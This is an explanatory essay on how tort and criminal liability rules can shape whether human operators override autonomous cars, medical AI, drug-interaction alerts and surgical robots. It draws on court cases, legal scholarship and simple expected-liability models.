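# How liability law can discourage people from overriding autonomous systems

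## Why doing nothing can be legally safer than taking over

Liability law determines who must pay when someone is harmed. Judges developed most of it around people who drove the car, treated the patient or ran the machinery themselves. Increasingly, a machine does the work while a person supervises and can stop it or take over. If the supervisor steps in and harm follows anyway, the injured party has an obvious person to sue, because the supervisor made the last decision. If the supervisor does nothing, the blame may fall on the machine's maker, or on nobody. A supervisor who knows this has a reason to hesitate, but finding out whether supervisors act on that reason requires evidence about their behaviour, which legal doctrine cannot supply.

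### A takeover in Mountain View

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 miles an hour along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a box truck. Waymo's test driver took manual control and steered right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 miles an hour had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake, and the two vehicles collided. The motorcyclist went to hospital. Waymo gave these details in its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a form that California's DMV collects after such crashes. Waymo attributed the takeover to "an abundance of caution" and recorded the crash under "Conventional Mode", not "Autonomous Mode".

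Waymo then simulated what its software would have done. Its chief executive reported in a 2018 blog post, *The very human challenge of safe driving*, that the software had been tracking both the motorcycle and the merging car, and would have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit nobody. Waymo had a commercial interest in that result and held the data behind it.

The test driver was an *operator*, a person who supervises an automated or autonomous system and can intervene. An *override* is any act by which an operator stops a system, takes over its task or rejects its output. A driver who grabs the wheel overrides the system, and so does a doctor who disregards a program's diagnosis. If Waymo's simulation is right, the Mountain View crash followed an *unnecessary override*, one that causes harm the system would have avoided. If the software would instead have hit the merging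 car, the swerve was a *failed override*, a justified override that does not prevent the harm or that causes a different harm. If the driver had done nothing and the cars had collided, that would have been a *missed intervention*, provided that taking over would have prevented the collision.

The driver could not have known at the time which of these cases he was in. Even afterwards, the answer depends on what would have happened if he had acted differently.

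### Negligence and the reasonable operator

Most claims against an operator would be for negligence, which is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a claimant in the United States must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a legally recognised injury. An article in Lawfare says that under American law, a person or company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk.

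Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke adrift. Under his formula, a person is careless if they omit a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Courts usually judge professionals by the practice of their peers. Under the Bolam test, which English courts use and which is named after a 1957 hospital case, clinicians are not liable if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

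*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how these rules apply to artificial intelligence when nobody intended the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of senior lawyers and judges, coordinated the statement, which is guidance and does not bind courts. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's reading of it for clinical cases, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), professionals who fail to exercise proper oversight of an AI system's output risk a finding of negligence, and so, potentially, does a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours.

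### Harming someone and failing to protect them

Much of the worry about overrides comes from the sharp distinction courts draw between making matters worse and failing to help. The leading recent English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A driver skidded on black ice and called the emergency services. The police put up a warning sign and cleared the debris, then removed the sign and left with the ice still there. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the same patch and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers. Tindall's widow sued the police and lost because, on the assumed facts, the police had left the road no more dangerous than if they had never come.

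The doctrine depends on that comparison. In the full judgment, which Doughty Street Chambers has posted, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows explain that the baseline is what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing at all and never begun the activity. They illustrate it with three claims against fire brigades that the Court of Appeal decided together in 1997. In Hampshire, firefighters arrived at a burning building and turned off its automatic sprinklers. The fire spread and destroyed the premises, and the brigade was liable because it could not show that the building would have burned down without its visit. A London brigade was not liable for leaving a site without checking the neighbouring premises, where a fire later broke out, and a West Yorkshire brigade was not liable for failing to find enough working hydrants to save a chapel.

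A volunteer therefore faces no liability for staying away, or for a clumsy rescue attempt that leaves the victim no worse off, but can be liable for an attempt that adds to the harm. Many legislatures have since passed statutes that protect rescuers. The Hampshire firefighters did something close to a modern unnecessary override when they switched off an automatic system that was working. Under *Tindall*, a person who intervenes can also be liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that doing so might stop somebody else's rescue or warning, a ground the court had not accepted before. Mrs Tindall could not use it, because the police had no reason to know that the first driver had been flagging down traffic.

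### Most operators are not bystanders

The law plainly favours doing nothing for passing strangers, but most operators are not in that position. The same judgment lists situations in which a person must take care to protect someone from a danger they did not create: when they have assumed responsibility for that person, have prevented someone else from protecting them, have special control over the danger, or have a status that creates the obligation. A doctor has assumed responsibility for the patient whose scan the software is reading. A control-room worker may have assumed responsibility and also have special control over the danger.

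The argument for holding drivers liable is more direct. Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows discuss a motorist who parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, so that the car rolls into another vehicle. Although forgetting the handbrake looks like an omission, it counts as making matters worse, because the damage would not have occurred if the motorist had not been driving at all. The judges were not writing about automation, but their reasoning also applies to someone who sets off in a car and lets software steer. That person has still put a car on the road, so sitting still as it drifts towards a cyclist is a way of driving badly, and they cannot escape liability by comparing themselves to a bystander.

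An operator's risk of liability for failing to intervene depends a good deal on whether they could have seen the error. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, uses the example of a drone that its trainers wanted to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned that leaving the circle was the quickest way in. If a person had been at the joystick following the software's instructions, that person would be responsible for obeying an order that made no sense. In Selbst's subtler medical example, a hospital model had learned that asthma patients were less likely to die of pneumonia, probably because they sought and received care sooner. Its builders had made the model interpretable, so a doctor could see the link, and failing to overrule it could be malpractice.

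But many systems are useful because they find patterns that no clinician would recognise. Selbst argues that a doctor then has no principled basis for contradicting the output, and that negligence law cannot require the impossible. An operator who follows an output with an undetectable error has a good defence, and a stronger one than an operator who overrides a correct output on a hunch, though a responsible body of colleagues might still support the override.

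Causation is also often harder to prove when an operator fails to intervene than when they take over. The claimant must show what would probably have happened with reasonable care, and Clyde & Co point out that this may be hard where nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly. A takeover often leaves a simpler sequence to prove, such as that the operator turned the wheel and the car hit the motorcycle. The operator may have a strong argument that the alternative was worse, but the evidence for it may be on the manufacturer's servers.

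The sudden emergency doctrine can make taking over less legally risky, because courts judge a person who faces an unexpected danger by what is reasonable under that pressure. *Freedom from Control, Freedom from Choice?*, an article on autonomous vehicles, draws on Judge Carlin's opinion in *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, a 1941 New York case. A taxi driver with an armed robber aboard had jumped from the moving cab, which ran on and injured a mother and two children. Carlin held that the driver had not been negligent, since a reasonable person takes decent care for others but still values his own life.

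This allowance should help operators who choose badly in a crisis, as the Waymo driver may have done. A claimant would reply, though, that test drivers train for such moments. The allowance does little for an operator who was not paying attention, so on this point someone who acted is in a stronger legal position than someone who missed the danger. Selbst, following the legal scholar Mark Grady, notes that negligence law punishes even a momentary lapse of attention, although such lapses are common.

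### Who else might pay

An operator's legal risk also depends on how many others the claimant can sue, the most obvious being the maker. Under American product liability law, a claimant need not prove that a commercial seller was careless, only that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may lie in how the maker built the particular item, in the design, or in missing warnings. One reason courts have given for this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injured.

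Selbst expects product liability to dominate where a machine drives by itself, and negligence to dominate where a person uses AI as an aid. A takeover can instantly shift a case from product liability toward negligence. Australia's National Transport Commission has taken the position that the company certifying an automated driving system "controls" the vehicle while the system is engaged, which implies that control passes to a person who disengages it. Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, disputes that control passes so completely. Soh argues that control in tort law means influence over the risk, which includes more than physically steering the vehicle. Manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators also influence the risk, and on this view their responsibility need not end when a human takes over.

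In Britain, claims against the maker are harder to bring for some products, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits software poorly unless it is built into a physical object. Scanning equipment with built-in AI probably counts as a product, but a chatbot on a clinician's computer may not. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act's definition of a product.

When several people are at fault, a court can divide the loss among them. It can reduce an award if the injured person was also careless, and a defendant who has paid can seek a contribution from others responsible for the same damage. An operator may bear all of the loss, part of it, or none.

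Employers are often liable for that share, because vicarious liability makes them answerable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. But software is not a legal person, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for a mistake by the software alone. A claimant relying on vicarious liability has to show that a person was at fault, usually the one working most closely with the machine, even when the aim is to make the employer pay. English law offers an alternative, the non-delegable duty, which is an organisation's own obligation to see that care is taken. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the discussion of such duties as one of the most important additions to the Taskforce's final statement. A hospital trust that owes such a duty is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming a defective tool, though it may recover money from the developer afterwards.

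### The operator's arithmetic

These rules can set an operator's interests against everyone else's. Suppose a system left alone has a 30% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a takeover would cut that chance to 10%. Taking over would reduce the expected loss from $300,000 to $100,000, so the operator should do it.

Now suppose that the operator would personally bear 5% of a loss that followed inaction, because most of it would fall on the maker, but 60% of a loss that followed a takeover. Expected personal liability is 30% × $1 million × 5%, or $15,000, for sitting still. For taking over it is 10% × $1 million × 60%, or $60,000. The act that saves others $200,000 on average costs the operator $45,000. These shares are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

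| Operator's share after inaction | Operator's share after a takeover | Expected liability for inaction | Expected liability for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 20% | 60% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 60% | $120,000 | $60,000 |

At 40% the incentive has reversed, even though a takeover still attracts the larger share of blame. In general, a takeover pays for the operator when

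(probability of harm after a takeover) × (operator's share after a takeover) < (probability of harm after inaction) × (operator's share after inaction).

If the two harms differ in size, each side of the comparison must also be multiplied by the size of its loss. In the example, a takeover makes harm three times less likely, so the operator is no worse off legally as long as their share of the blame no more than triples. If their share is 5% for doing nothing and 60% for taking over, a takeover would have to bring the chance of harm below 2.5% to reduce their expected liability.

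If operators bore the same share of liability after inaction as after a takeover, whatever that share was, their interests would match everyone else's. Setting the share for inaction too high creates the opposite problem, unnecessary overrides. For example, if operators bore 60% after inaction and 20% after a takeover, they would gain by taking over even when this raised the chance of harm from 30% to 80%.

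Under a strict application of Hand's formula, shares like 5% and 60% should not arise. Taking over takes the operator almost no effort and prevents $200,000 of expected loss, so failing to do it is careless, while doing it with reasonable skill is not. A fully informed court would therefore hold the operator liable mostly for failing to act. The lopsided shares must have other causes, such as missing evidence, hindsight, a product claim that shifts blame away from a passive operator, or jurors' feelings about people who act, which researchers have begun to test in experiments. The concern about overrides thus rests mainly on how courts and claimants behave under uncertainty, and less on the formal rules than the story of the fire brigade and the sprinklers might suggest.

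### Insurance, employers and what money does not cover

Few operators would pay such sums themselves. Most places require motor insurance, and Soh observes that insurers often settle claims by rule of thumb, without anyone proving fault in court. In the no-fault systems of New Zealand, Israel, Sweden and Quebec, people can claim compensation simply because they were injured, and who was driving may not matter. If the operator is an employee, the employer will usually pay. If someone else covers the whole loss whether or not the operator takes over, both sides of the inequality fall to zero and the operator has no financial reason to hesitate.

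The incentive may then shift to whoever pays. A company like Waymo, which writes the software and employs the test driver, can expect to pay either way, so it benefits from whichever choice makes a crash less likely. But a hospital that buys its software from a vendor may be able to share the cost of a machine's error and not the cost of a clinician's unnecessary override. Clyde & Co also warn of "silent AI" exposure, where an insurance policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions.

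Insurance can't keep an operator out of prison or restore a professional licence. An operator may also lose their job or spend years under investigation before being cleared. These risks matter alongside financial liability, and for an employee with good insurance they may be nearly all that is at stake. They can arise from doing nothing as readily as from taking over.

### Blame and trust

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down shortly before the impact. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

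Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, treats the case as part of a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Her oldest example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that an automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error, but the information in the control room about the cooling water had been misleading, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the plant's filters.

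Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not theories of legal liability, though she thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and court decisions. Not every accident produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known.

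In her examples, the Three Mile Island operators took the blame for overriding a system and the Uber driver took the blame for failing to override one, so the examples do not show that doing nothing is safer. An operator who expects blame either way has no particular reason to do nothing, and has some reason to refuse the job.

Operators may instead hesitate for reasons unrelated to the law. One is *automation bias*, an excessive trust in a machine that leads operators to accept its output as correct and discount signs that it is wrong. Inattention looks much the same to an observer. Selbst describes the "handoff problem", in which drivers of partly automated cars monitor the road poorly when they aren't driving and are slow to re-engage when they must. He also describes "alert fatigue" among doctors, who receive so many needless warnings that they stop reading them.

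Fear of liability and automation bias call for different policies. Legal immunity might persuade an operator to intervene if they see the danger but hold back for fear of liability. It would not move an operator with automation bias, who has not accepted that there is a danger, though better displays or training might. The two can also reinforce each other, since following the machine feels safer to someone who already trusts it and knows the log will show they followed it. An accident record containing only "the operator did not intervene" fits either explanation. To separate them, a researcher would have to change the liability rule while keeping the machine the same, or find out whether the operator had recognised the danger before deciding not to intervene.

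## Clinicians who disagree with medical AI or must take over from a machine

Most medical AI gives advice, such as a reading of a scan or a suggested dose, and a clinician decides what to do. The clinician overrides the system by rejecting its advice, which often leaves a record. Other machines work directly on the patient's body, and a surgeon who distrusts one has to stop it and finish by hand. These two kinds of override carry different legal risks. For ordinary treatment decisions, malpractice law already has a test of what the doctor should have done, and the AI's advice often makes no difference to the result.

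### Rejecting advice under current law

In a 2019 JAMA article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed when doctors would be liable for following or rejecting an AI recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (2021), by the management scholars Dai and Singh, describes one of their examples, the ovarian cancer drug bevacizumab. The standard dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, but some patients might do better on 75 mg. The software may recommend either dose, it may be right or wrong about the patient, and the doctor may follow or reject its advice, which makes eight cases. The last column of the table shows how the doctor's liability would change if courts treated the AI's advice as the standard of care, an alternative that Dai and Singh compare with present law.

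| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Doctor | Patient | Doctor liable today? | Liable if AI's advice set the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Comes to harm | Probably | Probably |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Comes to harm | Probably not | Probably not |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No | No |
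| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Comes to harm | Probably not | Probably |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Comes to harm | Probably | Probably not |
| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No | No |

Under current law, a doctor who gives standard care is normally not liable, whatever the software recommended and however badly the patient does. Rejecting the AI's advice therefore leads to liability in only one of the eight cases, where the software correctly recommended standard care and the doctor gave something else. That doctor would have faced liability even without the AI, and the recommendation mainly gives the patient's lawyer one more piece of evidence.

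A doctor who rejects an AI's nonstandard advice is usually protected from liability, even when the advice was right and the patient suffers for it. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Gerke described how doctors may hesitate to rely on a correct recommendation that departs from the standard of care, because that standard protects them. So for ordinary treatment decisions, doctors today face less legal risk from overriding unusual advice than from following it.

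The grid deliberately assumes only two treatments, one of which always works, so a correct override never leads to a bad outcome. But real patients can do badly on the right treatment. Suppose the software recommends the standard dose, a doctor correctly judges that it is too low for a patient and prescribes a higher one, and the patient dies anyway. The file then shows nonstandard care, a warning against it and a death. Few doctors would want to defend that file, even though the family would still have to prove that the standard dose would have done better.

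The grid also fits diagnosis less well than treatment. If software marks a possible bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist sees nothing, the radiologist has no standard option to choose instead. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, and the software's mark is evidence that it was visible. Mock jurors have been harder on radiologists in this position, according to the Axios news article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

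### If AI becomes the standard of care

If courts came to treat the AI's advice as the standard of care, clinicians would be legally safe following it but would risk liability if they rejected it and the patient came to harm. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that American law could move far in this direction without new legislation.

They argue that under negligence law, once a clearly better tool is available, care without it begins to look substandard. When machine-learning systems diagnose demonstrably better than people in some specialty, a hospital that relies on people alone will invite negligence claims against itself and its doctors. By the same reasoning, a doctor who uses the system but overrides it takes "a terrible malpractice risk" if the machine on its own has a significantly better chance of being right.

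Froomkin and his co-authors worry about future patients as well as current ones. Machine-learning systems learn from records of past diagnoses and outcomes. If doctors stop making independent diagnoses, new records will mostly reflect what earlier machines decided. If a system regularly misreads some set of symptoms and doctors act on the error every time, the records will never include the cases that would reveal it, and fewer specialists will remain who might notice. An override that is wrong for one patient can still provide information that helps others, but the doctor alone bears the legal risk.

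Froomkin and colleagues propose that the standard of care require meaningful human participation, so that a hospital could not meet its duty with a machine alone. They admit that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctors. It also leaves a harder problem unsolved, because requiring a doctor to participate does not protect a doctor who disagrees with the machine. They accept that a further rule would have to balance society's interest in human judgment against the patient's interest in the answer most likely to be correct.

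In 2019 they were writing about what might happen "someday". Since then, Microsoft has reported that its diagnostic system reached up to 85% accuracy on a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites that result but argues that it does not settle the legal question, at least in England. A system that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than a particular doctor treating a particular patient, and published accuracy figures seldom allow that comparison. Average accuracy can also hide poor results for groups underrepresented in the training data. Berz also shares Selbst's concern that doctors cannot judge outputs they cannot explain.

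Berz would therefore impose a duty to follow AI only under further conditions. A regulator must have approved the system, and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England, must have endorsed it for that use. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms what drove the output. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice should have to explain why. General unease would not be enough, but a good explanation might be that the patient falls outside the population the developers designed the system for.

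This is more forgiving than the rule in the last column of the table, because a doctor who records reasons for rejecting the advice can be wrong without being negligent. Similarly, American courts usually protect doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of the profession accepts, even if most colleagues have abandoned it. But neither rule treats following the advice and rejecting it equally. Under Berz's proposal, a doctor who agrees with an endorsed system is presumed to have acted reasonably, while one who disagrees must explain why. Doctors therefore have the most reason to keep quiet when they strongly suspect an error but can't say why, as sometimes happens with experience.

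Hindsight adds to the legal pressure on doctors not to override a machine. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Among 1,000 women, the test would flag 9 of the 10 with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it. A doctor who dismissed all 98 flags would be right in about 89 cases, but those healthy women would have no reason to sue. Courts would hear only from the nine with cancer, each of whom would have a record showing that the doctor dismissed a warning.

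Dismissing every flag would still be bad medicine, since a 9% chance of cancer easily justifies another test. Ordering that test is also the legally safe response, and Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research that Bettelheim describes, fears that doctors will order too many follow-up scans for this reason. Much of the pressure against overriding medical AI applies when the system flags a problem, because a doctor who orders another test after an all-clear runs little legal risk.

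### How few cases courts have decided

These predictions rest on very little case law. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Some of the 51 did not involve medicine, and courts did not distinguish AI from ordinary software. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported that experts still saw few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in a field like radiology.

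The medical cases fall into three groups. One group concerns software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing drug-management screen had made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they had not. Another concerns software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, a patient received a lethal dose of morphine after somebody made a mistake reprogramming an infusion pump, and the physicians, a technician and the clinic were all sued.

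The remaining group, in which a clinician consults software and then decides, fits the grid most closely. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 Alabama case, physicians accepted the output of a heart-screening program that had classified a young adult as normal despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The case went to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have questioned the output or reached the right answer themselves. The court dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to physicians, so their power to override the software helped make them the defendants.

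*Sampson* is about a missed intervention, and none of the disputes that Mello and Guha describe in their policy brief arose because a clinician rejected correct advice. This is weak evidence about the true risk, since many claims settle without a judgment. But a doctor who looked to these decisions for guidance would find more reason to question software than to follow it.

Claimants would find it difficult to sue the software's maker. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and they expect claimants to identify a specific design flaw, which is hard to do with an opaque model. Federal law bars some state claims over devices that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Each of these obstacles gives claimants more reason to sue the clinician, whether the clinician followed the software or rejected it. A claimant suing over either choice must show that it was unreasonable,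 which is also difficult when a model works well for some groups of patients and poorly for others.

### Deciding whether to ask

A doctor who fears a record of disagreement can avoid creating one by not consulting the AI. Dai and Singh built a mathematical model of that choice. In the model, a patient needs either the standard or the nonstandard treatment, and the doctor initially assigns probability α to the standard one being right. The doctor cares about the patient, income and lawsuits. Nonstandard treatment earns an extra fee but can lead to liability if it harms the patient, while standard treatment carries no liability.

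Without AI, the doctor chooses nonstandard treatment when α is below

(1 + θr/(u + h)) / (2 + θl/(u + h)).

Here u is the patient's gain from the right treatment, h is the harm from the wrong one, r is the doctor's extra fee, l is the expected liability after nonstandard treatment causes harm, and θ is the weight the doctor gives to money and lawsuits. A doctor who cared only about the patient would switch at one half. The formula also gives one half if l is twice r, because a doctor who is evenly unsure will cause harm half the time with the nonstandard treatment, so half of l cancels the fee. In this simple model, liability set at that level leads a self-interested doctor to make the same choices as one who cares only about the patient.

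Adding AI upsets the balance. The AI recommends the right treatment with a probability ρ above one half, and the doctor earns a fee for using it. Its recommendation can also come up in court. If the AI recommended standard care and the doctor gave a nonstandard treatment, suing becomes easier and the doctor's expected liability rises by an amount l_AI. If the AI recommended the nonstandard treatment that the doctor gave, expected liability falls by the same amount.

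Take a doctor who has already settled on nonstandard treatment and will ignore whatever the AI recommends. Harm occurs only if standard care was right, which has probability α. In those cases the AI will have contradicted the doctor with probability ρ and agreed with probability 1 − ρ. The doctor's expected liability is therefore

α × [l + (2ρ − 1) × l_AI].

Consulting the AI adds α(2ρ − 1) × l_AI to the doctor's expected liability, where α is the doctor's estimate of the chance that standard care is right and ρ is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor sees only a 5% chance that standard care is right, the addition is 3% of l_AI, which the fee may easily cover. At a 30% chance, it is 18% of l_AI, and the doctor may prefer not to consult the AI. If the AI's accuracy then improves to 95%, the addition rises to 27%. A more accurate AI can therefore discourage a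 doctor from using it, because it is more likely to have given the right answer when the doctor is wrong.

As a result, doctors in the model use AI too much in easy cases and sometimes avoid it in harder ones, where it could have improved the decision. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns*, Dai says doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them. Making the AI's advice the new standard of care does not solve the problem, because underuse and overuse each fall for some patients and rise for others.

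Dai and Singh derived these results from assumptions, without observing doctors. Their model assumes that standard care gives complete immunity and that the court can always see what the AI recommended. Part of the overuse in the model comes from the fee, so it would shrink if insurers paid only when doctors followed the advice. Most importantly, the model assumes that doctors can choose not to consult the AI. A radiologist whose hospital runs software on every scan has no such choice, and any disagreement is recorded whether or not the advice was worth having. The model shows that liability could discourage doctors from seeking a second opinion that they might have to reject. Finding out whether it does so in practice would take data on which patients doctors consult AI about, and on how that changes when the liability rule changes.

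### Drug-interaction alerts

Doctors routinely overrode software well before modern AI. Electronic prescribing software checks each order against a list of drugs that interact badly and warns the doctor if it finds a match. Ridgely and Greenberg, in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), cite a review that includes a study in which 11% of orders triggered alerts and clinicians overrode 88% of them. Other studies found override rates of 89%. At the first study's rates, 1,000 orders would produce 110 alerts and about 97 logged overrides.

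Most of these overrides were probably sensible. Clinicians who were asked about alerts as they appeared rated only one in nine as helpful. But the few important warnings look like the rest, so clinicians with alert fatigue can miss them.

A shorter list of interactions would have helped, but vendors feared liability. Their lawyers had advised them that a patient harmed by an interaction missing from the list might sue, so they included almost everything. Many vendors also used contracts to stop hospitals from changing the software's severity ratings, and to pass legal risk to hospitals that modified anything. Even a trivial change could let the vendor argue that the hospital had caused the accident. Hospitals also have their own duties to patients, including providing safe equipment and adequate rules, and can be liable for a flaw they knew or should have known about. If a hospital committee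 switched off a warning that later proved relevant, its decision would be evidence against it.

The prescribing doctor was in the worst position, because nobody could attend to every alert and the software recorded each one the doctor dismissed. Ridgely and Greenberg called this a Catch-22 and thought such a system might be worse for doctors than no system.

The lawsuits people feared were rare. The two authors searched a national database of verdicts and settlements and found 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over drug interactions. A similar search of a second database found none. The authors also pointed out that too many useless warnings might count as a defective design, in which case the vendors' caution could have increased their own legal risk.

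Liability seems to have deterred clinicians from overriding alerts less than it deterred vendors and hospitals from removing them. Clinicians rejected nearly nine alerts in ten, even though each rejection went into a log that a patient's lawyer could later obtain. They were busy, the alerts were usually unhelpful, and suits were uncommon. Vendors and hospitals kept poor warnings switched on because removing one was a visible decision that somebody might have to defend. The evidence for this effect on vendors and hospitals comes largely from accounts of what lawyers advised, not from a comparison of vendors facing different rules.

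Doctors may not treat AI the same way. A doctor who dismisses an alert that is nearly always unhelpful has colleagues who do the same, and their practice helps define reasonable care. Far fewer colleagues would join a doctor in rejecting a system that is nearly always right. Ridgely and Greenberg doubted that legal immunity was the main answer. They thought it would be unnecessary if the alerts worked well and of little help if they did not, and they favoured a shorter list of alerts that experts had agreed on.

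### Taking over from a surgical robot

A doctor who rejects an AI recommendation usually has time to think and another treatment available, but a surgeon who takes over from a robot may have only a few seconds to act while the patient has an open wound. In *Trusting Robots*, De Snaijer examines how Swiss criminal law applies to the surgeon. Prosecutors can charge a surgeon whose negligence injures a patient.

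A surgeon's duties depend on how much the robot does. The widely used da Vinci robot moves only when the surgeon works its joysticks and pedals, so the law treats it much like a scalpel. Other robots carry out part of the operation themselves. CARLO cuts bone with a laser along a path the surgeon has programmed, and uses sensors to check its progress. STAR stitches soft tissue and adjusts as the tissue moves, and in 60% of cases it needs no human help with the stitching. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) sets out six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, like those used for cars. The surgeon does less at each higher level but still has a role. When the paper was written, level 3 robots were available and engineers were developing level 4.

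To take over from a surgical robot, a surgeon must notice the problem, regain control, and complete the operation by another method. The surgeon must be able to do this at any point, because a robot can lose power or move in unintended ways. That requires skill in operating without the robot, which surgeons may be losing. Froomkin and colleagues mention complaints that robotic surgery already leaves trainees with less surgical skill.

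Under the Swiss legal doctrine of *Übernahmeverschulden*, people who accept a task they cannot handle are negligent for having accepted it. A surgeon who cannot finish an operation without the robot is therefore at fault from the start, and gains nothing by standing back when the robot fails. The doctrine removes one reason for doing nothing, and gives surgeons a reason to practise or to refuse the case.

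While a robot works independently, the surgeon must watch it and intervene if they realise that harm may occur. But if the robot cuts healthy tissue and a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time, the surgeon has not been negligent.

The robot may also prompt the surgeon to act, or warn against a plan. The surgeon must then understand the alert, check whether it is correct and respond adequately. A surgeon who ignores an alert because they do not understand it, or were not paying attention, is criminally negligent if harm results. If the surgeon understands the alert but thinks it is mistaken, they may override it, but they need a valid reason and should document that reason. For example, if CARLO warns that it can't cut a bone in a certain way and the surgeon goes ahead, the file should explain why. De Snaijer expects the need for justification to grow as robots prove reliable,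 until ignoring a robot that is part of accepted practice would probably be negligent or worse. Berz's position on diagnostic AI is similar in that disagreement is lawful but requires an explanation.

#### The principle of trust

Under the *principle of trust*, which Swiss courts developed for road traffic and later applied to medicine, members of a surgical team may assume that their colleagues are doing their own jobs with proper care. A surgeon, for example, may rely on the anaesthetist unless there are concrete signs that something is wrong. A senior surgeon must still select, instruct and monitor assistants, but does not have to watch them constantly.

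So far the principle covers only reliance on human beings. One reason is that a robot cannot commit a crime, so if surgeons could escape responsibility by trusting the robot, perhaps nobody would be responsible. De Snaijer argues that this is too harsh, because it makes surgeons answerable for every movement of a machine that hospitals bought because it is faster and more precise than a surgeon. De Snaijer proposes that surgeons be allowed to trust a robot once a competent authority has certified it as safe. Before that, for instance during a trial, they would have to distrust it. Even with a certified robot, they would have to step in if they noticed a defect.

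This would make criminal liability for missed interventions more reasonable, since nobody can check each movement of a laser. It would do less for a surgeon who stops a certified robot and then injures the patient, because only a surgeon who left the robot alone could point to the certificate. If there was a concrete sign of danger, the duty to intervene is a good defence for a takeover that fails. If the sign was ambiguous, such as a movement that looked slightly wrong, the principle of trust would protect a surgeon who waited, but one who acted would have to show that the suspicion was justified. A certificate also describes how a type of robot performed in assessment, so it cannot establish that a particular machine is working properly on the day of surgery.

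Harm in robotic surgery can come from the interaction of parts that different companies and people control, even when none of them was clearly incompetent. To address this, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", contract terms modelled on the standard ones that settle who bears which risk in international trade. Such terms could specify who is responsible during a handover, but they would help surgeons only if they did not make surgeons bear all the risk from the moment they touched the controls.

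Automated insulin delivery raises a different problem because the operator is usually the patient. The system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts a pump, and the patient can suspend the pump or give a dose by hand. Patients who override the system and injure themselves don't risk being sued for it, but they may weaken their own claim against the manufacturer if a court finds the override careless. A nurse or parent who takes over for someone else does risk being sued.

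### Makers who accept liability

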